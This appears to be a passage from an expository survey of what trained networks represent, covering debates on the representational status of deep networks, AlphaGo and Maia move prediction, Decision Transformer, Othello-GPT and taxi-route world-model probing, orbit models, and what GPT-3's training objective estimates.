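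This account handles the two cases best, because it allows a different answer for each question. A high score justifies the hospital in expecting high costs, and even more illness than a low score would suggest. It doesn't justify concluding that a Black patient and a white patient with equal scores are equally ill, because Obermeyer and colleagues found otherwise. Centaur's tests support inferences about how people will choose when a familiar task has a new cover story, but they give much less support to inferences about the steps people take to decide. The account is less helpful with complete failures. If a model must support justified inferences to represent something, it is unclear how a model that supports none could still misrepresent its target.

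### Whether deep networks represent their targets

In a linear model of health costs, each coefficient has a meaning, such as the number of dollars that one more hospital stay adds when everything else is equal. This isn't true of deep networks, where a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated features and a single weight may correspond to nothing about patients. For this reason, Kieval reports, the philosopher Florian Boge doubted in 2022 that the inside of a network has enough conceptual content to support inferences about the world.

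Emily Sullivan replied in 2023 that scientists already learn from models that look very little like their targets. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation moves counters around a checkerboard according to a mild preference for similar neighbours. No city works like that, yet the model shows how strong segregation could arise from weak preferences. Sullivan argues that deep networks represent their targets in the way such idealised "toy" models do. On her view, representation depends on how people interpret the model, so a model can represent a target it does not resemble.

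Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also compares networks to highly idealised models, but he starts from their inputs and outputs. These are numbers that stand for measured quantities such as height and weight, which he takes to be enough for the network to represent its target. He finds no good reason to treat the layers in between as a detailed picture of the target. Some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, can seem to show that a network recognises an eagle by its beak and white head, but others suggest that networks may rely on the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. A resemblance to the brain is not a good reason either, since the visual cortex has about ten times as much feedback as forward signalling and the networks he considers have no feedback.

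Duede's conclusion concerns the available evidence, and he allows that the inner layers might contain more. Experiments on networks trained on Othello games and taxi routes examine this directly. However, his argument about outputs does not identify a single target for the hospital tool. It relies on people interpreting an output as a state of the target, and on the output matching the form of the data about that state. The hospital interprets the score as need, while the data are about cost.

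Kieval thinks Sullivan's comparison misses how people work with toy models. People reason about the parts of a toy model and map them onto parts of the target, whereas users of a generic deep network simply run it and draw a conclusion about the world from its output. Kieval calls this second practice the bare form of inference. Accounts like Weisberg's, which require such a mapping, therefore exclude generic networks. Khalifa and colleagues' account also excludes them, because users do not interpret the network's parts. Suárez's account could be stretched to include them, but Kieval worries that almost any inference from one thing to another would then count as representation. He also thinks that examining a trained network afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because it may explain how the network works without giving people a usable representation of the target.

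Kieval's solution is to look at the architecture. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein shapes, is designed to encourage its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as real distances must. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". The designers cannot say what each internal state means, but they have used knowledge of proteins to limit what the network can learn, which gives them some reason to think it has captured real structure. He also counts GraphCast among the successful networks with specially tailored designs.

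Kieval concludes that networks represent their targets only when their design includes theoretical knowledge of those targets, and that generic networks provide weaker support for inferences. The second claim is easier to defend, because designs can include more or less theory, and testing a generic network on new kinds of data can also give people reason to trust it. In the hospital case, a suitable or transparent architecture would not have been enough. Every coefficient in a linear regression trained on cost would have had a clear meaning, but the model could still have underestimated the needs of Black patients. The remedy that worked was to change the label while keeping the existing model infrastructure.

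Kieval sets aside networks used as models of cognition, which he regards as a special case with different methods. His example is research that matches the layers of image-recognition networks to stages of visual processing in primates. Centaur is meant to be a model of cognition, but it uses Llama's architecture, which has no psychological theory built into it. Binz and colleagues suggest using Psych-101 to train networks with different architectures from scratch, for example to compare an attention-based design with one that has a separate memory. If one design predicted people's choices better than another trained on the same data with the same loss, that would be some evidence about how people process information.

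## Go and chess: predicting a player, and playing to win

Centaur predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments. Networks can learn to predict the moves of Go and chess players in much the same way, and these networks can also play the games. Researchers can therefore separately measure how often a network picks the move a person made and how often it wins.

### AlphaGo's two move networks

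Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues began by training a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network's first choice matched the human's move in 57.0 per cent of positions kept back for testing, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result.

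They then copied this network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it.

The two training rules look almost the same. In the first, each step moves the parameters θ in the direction that makes the human's move *a* in position *s* more probable:

∂ log *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂θ

In the second, *a* is the move the network itself played, and the result of the game, *z*, multiplies the step:

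*z* × ∂ log *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂θ

The first rule makes a human's move more probable even if the human went on to lose. The second makes the network's own moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. (Developers train language models on rewards with updates of the same general kind.)

Playing without lookahead, the reward-trained copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that predicted human moves. The full AlphaGo program looks ahead using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, giving more simulations to moves that the network rates as probable and that have turned out well so far, and then plays the move it has tried most. Silver and colleagues found that the human-predicting network guided this search better, although it was the weaker player. They suggest that this is because people choose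 among a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on one.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind (2017) announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without human games and so was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it works. A single network outputs a probability *p* for every move and a number *v* that estimates who will win. It starts with random parameters and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The fraction of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. With *z* again standing for the result, the loss is

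(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. These are the squared error of the weather networks and the cross-entropy of language models. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so learning to predict the search improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search better. Here the result of the game doesn't multiply any step, as it did in AlphaGo. It serves as the label for *v*.

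For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture on human games from KGS. They used the same loss with less weight on the squared error and set π to 1 for the move the human played. They then tested the networks on a separate collection of professional games.

| Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|
| Human games | **54.3%** |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% |

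*How often each network's first choice was the professional's move.*

The network trained on human games was the best at predicting human moves, but the self-play program was beating it after less than 24 hours of training.

Predicting experts and playing well still overlap a great deal. The self-play networks picked the professional's move about half the time without having seen a human game, presumably because the networks and professionals both tend to find good moves. Among AlphaGo's human-trained networks, small gains in prediction accuracy came with large gains in playing strength. The self-play networks may also have been better at predicting who would win professional games. The human-trained network is described as better at this in the manuscript's main text, but the manuscript's table lists a lower error for self-play (0.177 against 0.207).

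A program that starts by training on human games can still surpass human players if it later trains on something else. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm but started from a network trained on human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, Master reached 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network reached only 3,055, so a large part of the program's strength came from the search.

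### Maia: predicting ordinary chess players

Most chess programs try to win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, instead wanted one that would make the moves of ordinary players, including the bad ones. They took their architecture from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaGo Zero does, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess. The result, Maia, was a set of nine networks. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one band of ratings, from 1100 to 1900. (The average Lichess rating was 1525.)

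The Maia networks matched human moves between 46 and 53 per cent of the time. Versions of Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, matched them 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and versions of Leela at most 46 per cent. Each Maia network was also most accurate for players rated close to those in its training data, which was not true of the engines.

Limiting how far ahead Stockfish can look, the usual way to weaken it, did not make it play like a weak person. Every limited version matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the strongest version of Stockfish was the best at predicting even fairly weak players. In contrast, adding search to Maia lowered its match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though search normally makes a program stronger.

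*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all levels of skill. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, Maia-3. On a shared test of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of human moves, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 51.6 per cent for the original Maia. The best earlier system, Allie, reached 55.9 per cent with more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026) describes a human-imitation network for the Go program KataGo.

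Maia-3 predicts human moves better when it receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. The best move in chess depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as the one on repetition. But people follow plans, and their earlier moves give clues to those plans.

The time left on the clock also helps predict a player's moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added the players' remaining time to a network of the same design as Maia-3's. Under Maia-3's test conditions, the new version was slightly more accurate, at 57.88 per cent against 57.46. The gap was wider, 56.79 against 55.45, when the test included very fast games and the last seconds of slower ones, both of which Maia-3's training had left out.

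They also tested a smaller network that takes the remaining clock time as an input, varying the time while keeping the board the same. In positions where players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, the players blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves and the network on 11.4 per cent. When the researchers entered a comfortable amount of time instead, the network's blunder rate on the same boards fell to 9.0 per cent. The network therefore played worse with the accurate clock time, as a model of people should.

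Monroe and colleagues also used their architecture to play to win. They trained a larger network on games Leela played against itself, with the search's choices as labels instead of human moves. The network raised the full Leela program's rating by more than 100 Elo points, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Both projects used supervised learning and nearly identical designs, and they differed mainly in whose moves the labels recorded.

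### A strong player trained only to predict

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network without self-play or reward. They collected the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion labels. They divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 bins and trained transformers with a cross-entropy loss to predict the bin containing each estimate, spreading each label slightly over neighbouring bins.

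A short program plays by running the network on every legal move and picking the one with the highest average predicted chance of winning. The network doesn't search through later moves. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorised positions cannot explain this rating, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

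| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | – | 2711 |

*Elo ratings from a tournament among programs, which are not comparable with ratings against people. AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero's successor. For AlphaZero and Leela, the column without search uses only the network's estimate of who is winning.*

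The network is a predictor in the strict sense, because anyone can check its outputs by running Stockfish for 50 milliseconds. When the short program picks the move with the best estimate, the combined system chooses moves for their effect on the result. The network also has a milder version of the hospital tool's problem. Its stated target is the chance of winning, but its training labels are Stockfish's quick estimates of that chance, so a network that minimised its loss perfectly would repeat Stockfish's mistakes.

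The Go network trained on human moves, AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities, Maia and this network were all trained with cross-entropy loss, so the kind of loss cannot distinguish a model of players from a player. To tell them apart, one has to know what the labels record and what the rest of the program does with the outputs.

### Outplaying the players in the data

A network trained to predict the moves of weak players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to continue the written records of Lichess games. They trained each network only on games by players below a maximum rating, and gave it neither the players' ratings nor a picture of the board. The networks then played 300 games each against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

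The networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001, where they nearly always select the most probable continuation. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, meaning that a model achieves a higher average reward than the best player who produced its training data.

Their explanation is that a low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position three players each find the good move with probability 0.6, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A network trained on equal numbers of their games should give the good move 0.6 and each mistake 0.4/3, or about 0.133. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampling rule squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The good move then has a probability of

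0.6² / (0.6² + 3 × 0.133²) = 0.36 / 0.413 ≈ 0.87

(The formula in Zhang and colleagues' proofs is slightly different, but it also approaches the most probable move as the temperature falls.)

Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities for one of these players gives the good move 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. The rise from 0.6 to 0.69 comes from making an inconsistent player more consistent. The further rise to 0.87 comes from the players' different weaknesses, since all three favor the good move but only one makes each mistake.

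At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move like a player picked at random from the group, so its average reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this assuming that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. They note that without this assumption, a model might outdo the best player even at this temperature.

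Low temperatures can also make play worse. If each player finds the good move with probability 0.4 and they all otherwise make the same mistake, squaring lowers the good move's probability to about 0.31. Near a temperature of zero, the network would make the shared mistake every time. If the mistakes were split evenly among three moves, squaring would instead raise the good move's probability from 0.4 to 0.57. Several poor players can also outvote one excellent player. A low temperature therefore produces transcendence only if the most probable moves, taken over all positions, earn more than the best player's moves.

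The network limited to a rating of 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in the data, as their theory would suggest.

The vote also complicates the results for Maia, because move-matching tests count only a network's most probable move. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, a network that always plays the good move matches a randomly chosen player 60 per cent of the time. A network that samples from the correct probabilities makes mistakes as often as the players do, but matches only 41 per cent of the time. So the system with the better matching score can be the less realistic opponent. Dziwniel and Lu avoided this problem in their comparison of blunders by sampling at a temperature of 1.

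### Decision Transformer: predicting from a high score

Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as input and predicts different moves for different ratings. Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) uses the same idea with a score instead of a rating. *ACT* (2023) describes Decision Transformer's training data as recordings of earlier attempts at a task. For each step of an attempt, a program adds up the rewards that came afterwards to get the return-to-go. A transformer learns to predict the next action from the returns-to-go, situations and actions so far.

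To use the trained network, an operator enters a high return as though it had already happened and carries out the action the network predicts. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the return still wanted and runs the network again. The network was trained only to predict recorded actions, but the system acts in ways that tend to produce high scores.

Bayes' rule shows why. For a situation *s*, an action *a* and a return *R*,

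*p*(*a* | *s*, *R*) = *p*(*a* | *s*) × *p*(*R* | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*R* | *s*)

The first factor is how often the action occurs in the recordings. The second is how often it led to the return the operator entered. Entering a high return therefore favours actions that often preceded high returns.

The transformer itself seems to matter less than this conditioning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a simple network by Emmons and colleagues that predicts an action from the current situation and a desired return. The network matched Decision Transformer on most datasets in a standard benchmark of simulated movement tasks, with a small fraction of the parameters.

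*ACT* also describes a difficulty with combining parts of different attempts. Suppose some recorded attempts go from a house to a crossroads and then get lost, while others start at the crossroads and reach the goal. Together they contain the full route, but no attempt that starts at the house has a high return. Many other methods of learning from recordings can join the two parts because they estimate how good it is to be at the crossroads.

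Games of chance cause a more basic failure. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a gambling example with three actions in which Decision Transformer fails even with infinite data. Two actions are enough to show the problem. Half the recorded players take a sure 6 points, and the others gamble for a 10 per cent chance of 10 points and otherwise get nothing. If the operator asks for 10 points, the network predicts a gamble with probability 1, because every player who scored 10 had gambled. But gambling earns 1 point on average, compared with 6 for the sure option.

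More data wouldn't help, because the network's probability for what a player who scored 10 had done is already exactly right. The operator needs a different probability, that of each outcome after a gamble. Asking for 6 points would produce the sensible choice here, but the operator would have to know beforehand that 6 was the best achievable average. According to the survey, conditioning on a return recovers the best policy only if chance plays little part in the task, or if the requested return matches what the best policy would achieve.

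## Othello, taxi routes and planetary orbits: what sequence predictors hold inside

Zhang and colleagues' chess networks learned from written records of games, with no picture of the board. To continue such a record with a legal move, a program could keep track of where the pieces are, or it could rely on many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Either method can give a low loss, so to tell which one a network uses, researchers have to look inside it or test it in situations that its training data did not cover. They mostly use artificial data, because they then know exactly what produced the sequences.

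### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on colours that keep changing during the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, and the loss is cross-entropy on the next token. They didn't give the network the rules or tell it which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

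The most probable move predicted by the version trained on synthetic games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a network's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer. The researchers ran the network on many partial games, recorded the activations after one layer, and labelled each recording with the true board, which an ordinary program can work out from the moves. They then trained the probe to output "black", "white" or "empty" for each square, keeping the network's own parameters fixed, and tested it on recordings not used in training.

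Even a network with random parameters passes on some information about the moves, and a probe might recover part of the board from that. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on an untrained network as a control.

| Network | Illegal top moves | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
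| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Probe errors are the share of squares classified wrongly, at the layer where each probe did best.*

A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, did little better on the trained networks than on the control, but a probe with one hidden layer did far better.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the network a partial game, adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, and then ran the remaining layers. A network that uses the board should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board. Each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed counted as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network made 0.12 errors on average with the edit and 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures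 were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game contained these boards, so the network could not have memorized the legal moves for them.

The top move of the Othello network trained on synthetic games depended mainly on the discs that made the move legal, while that of the network trained on championship games also depended on many other squares. This fits what each network was trained to predict, since the next move in a synthetic game could be any legal move, whereas in a championship game it is an expert's choice.

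### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the synthetic version to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent, up from 75.0 per cent when the categories were black and white.

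Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so whether "my" disc is black depends on whether the move is odd or even. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and +1 for an odd move and −1 for an even one, a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of two such numbers gives their product, so although a linear probe can read "mine" directly, it cannot convert it to "black".

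Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. To change the owner of a disc, they added one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per case. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a method simpler than computing the full board may be enough. The edits still worked in late positions, though, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler method.

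Later studies mostly support these findings. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linear code for the board even in a single-layer transformer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline for probes. Much of the board can be predicted from which player played on each square, without working out any flips, so a probe should be compared with that baseline as well as with random parameters. Under this test, the evidence that models represent the board is strongest for the "mine or theirs" code.

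### What a perfect predictor must keep track of

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, but often a sequence reveals only part of what produced it. A hidden Markov process is a simple source of such sequences. It moves between hidden states and outputs a token at each step, with fixed probabilities.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a process that outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each state. That set of probabilities is called a belief state, a technical term that applies equally to people and programs. After a token *x*, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state *j*:

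*b*′(*j*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b*(*i*) *p*(*x*, *j* | *i*) / *p*(*x*)

Here *b*(*i*) is the old probability of state *i*, and *p*(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the chance that the process outputs *x* and moves from *i* to *j*. Dividing by *p*(*x*), the overall chance of *x*, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
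|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The best prediction for the next token is the same after 01 as after 10. But if that token is 0 in both cases, the following token must be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. A predictor that carried forward only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish the two cases. To keep the loss low at later positions, a predictor needs a separate summary for any two pasts that lead to different futures, even if the difference appears only several tokens later.

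This argument applies directly to networks that carry a single summary from step to step. A transformer has access to all the earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues test the argument as a hypothesis for transformers. They trained small transformers on two processes. For one of these, a three-state process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Linear regression from the 64 activations in the final layer to the correct belief states reproduced this pattern. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

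The other process outputs two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so the final layer can drop the differences between them. Shai and colleagues found the belief states in the activations of all the layers together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's states closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but they matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

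Networks with equally low loss can store these distinctions in different ways. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked parameters that predicts the second process perfectly without encoding its belief states linearly. They point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Even when prediction favours the simplest of these processes, it cannot identify which one generated the data.

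The processes they studied had at most five hidden states, and they did not test whether the networks used the belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the work to two interacting agents and reports that transformers hold a separate belief state for each agent and rely on both states.

### Taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that at first seem similar to Othello-GPT. The training data were routes through Manhattan, represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-east". One dataset contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

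Nearly every top prediction was a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also prove that perfect next-token prediction would be enough to capture which sequences are legal. If a model gives positive probability to exactly the legal tokens after every legal sequence, it allows all the legal sequences and no others.

Almost perfect prediction guarantees much less than perfect prediction does. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and ignores the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

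They therefore tested longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal in only one of them. In a further test, a program sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one, as a road closure might.

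| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

*A model of the true map would score 1 throughout. The percentages are the chance of a random detour at each turn.*

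The poor scores for the first two networks are partly to be expected. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would do badly on the distinction test, because it gives almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn. After a detour, the network has to continue a kind of route that its training data never contained, and the loss does not determine what it should output there.

The network trained on random walks had all kinds of legal turns in its data, so a lack of variety can't explain its errors. Its compression score was 1.00 when the test covered only the next turn and 0.50 for full continuations. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors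 were not just occasional slips.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a quite different result for the same random-walk network by examining its internal activations. They averaged the activations at each intersection to find a characteristic pattern for that place. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time. Probes could also recover the next intersection for 89.2 per cent of the legal turns tested.

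Editing these patterns showed that the network used them. The researchers chose two intersections that were one move from the same destination but needed different turns to reach it, and replaced the first intersection's pattern with the second's. The network then gave the turn needed at the second intersection in 93 per cent of 200 cases. When the researchers substituted a random intersection's pattern instead, it gave that turn in only 8 per cent.

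Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to overlap between the patterns for different intersections. The network packs thousands of these patterns into a fairly small part of its activations, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it and lead to an illegal turn. The signal was especially weak when a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the strange map.

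When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout each ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Weak position signals therefore explain some of the failure, but much of it remains. Vafa and colleagues were right that the routes fit no coherent map, but the network may still contain one.

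The data made the largest difference. The share of intersections that could be identified reliably was 17.1 per cent in a network trained on the traffic routes and 99.6 per cent in one with the same architecture trained on the random walks. There were also three times as many random walks, so variety may not be the only cause. Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast on Vafa and colleagues' compression test, where the synthetic version scored 0.98 and the championship version 0.00.

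Architecture and loss matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped a great deal on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. It also adds a loss for predicting the network's own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, probes could recover 95 per cent of street connections with this loss, up from 82 per cent without it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improved its compression score on the shortest routes.

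### Planetary orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's gives the force on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* which account a sequence predictor would resemble. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

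Their main tool was an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test looks at what the network learns next, not at its activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of games with these labels.
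3. Record its outputs for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the outputs across all the copies.

A network that generalises by board should always give the same output for two games that reach the same board, and often give different outputs for games that reach different boards. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the same-board measure and 0.62 on the different-board measure, where 1 is perfect. A copy that started from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer generalise by board.

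The Othello networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Next-token loss on synthetic games most directly rewards distinguishing boards that allow different moves. The taxi network had a similar bias, since intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. Beckmann and colleagues found that this made many errors of position harmless.

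These results are consistent with the findings from editing Othello-GPT. A network can use an internal representation of the board to predict the next move and still, when fine-tuned on a few examples, come to rely on some other feature that fits them.

For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for very different physical states and different outputs for similar ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best described the network's outputs and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).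 The same search found the correct law every time for a model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the force on a light planet orbiting a heavy sun depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does. The network received only positions, so it could hardly infer that mass. But the lack of information about mass would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

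### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to the coordinate bins. The network starts with neighbouring bins as unrelated tokens and has to learn from the data that they are close together. In the released orbit network, the best linear readout of the coordinates from the token vectors still had an *R*² of only about 0.86. Such a distorted map of space makes it hard for a network to calculate distances accurately.

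They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and a squared-error loss, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.999) and the dimensions less well.

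Newton's laws suggest why. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*r*<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2*r*<sub>now</sub> − *r*<sub>before</sub> + *a*(Δ*t*)²

where *a* is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that has only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to work out the acceleration to predict well. The probes show that the force is present in the activations, though not that the network could apply it to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

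The networks that could use more positions made more accurate long-range predictions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Someone choosing between Liu and colleagues' networks by prediction error would therefore have picked a Keplerian network over a Newtonian one.

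## Base language models: what next-token prediction predicts

The researchers who trained networks on taxi routes and simulated orbits knew exactly what had produced their sequences. Nobody has a comparable account of what produces internet text, so it is harder to say what a base language model's probabilities estimate. People even disagree about how to state the model's training objective.

### What was GPT-3's objective?

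OpenAI released the base language model GPT-3 in 2020. Its objective has at least four possible descriptions:

- predict the next word
- predict the next word of typical internet text from 2019
- predict the next word of a text drawn at random from dataset D, OpenAI's training collection, with the weights OpenAI gave to its parts
- predict the next word of a text drawn at random from the portion of D that GPT-3 actually processed

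The estimand depends on the dataset, which the shortest description leaves out, and on the proportions within it. For example, a corpus might consist of two recipe sites, with a phrase that continues with *aubergine* 80 per cent of the time on the British site and 10 per cent on the American one. If training draws the phrase equally often from both sites, the estimand for *aubergine* is 0.45. If it draws the phrase three times as often from the British site, the estimand is about 0.63.

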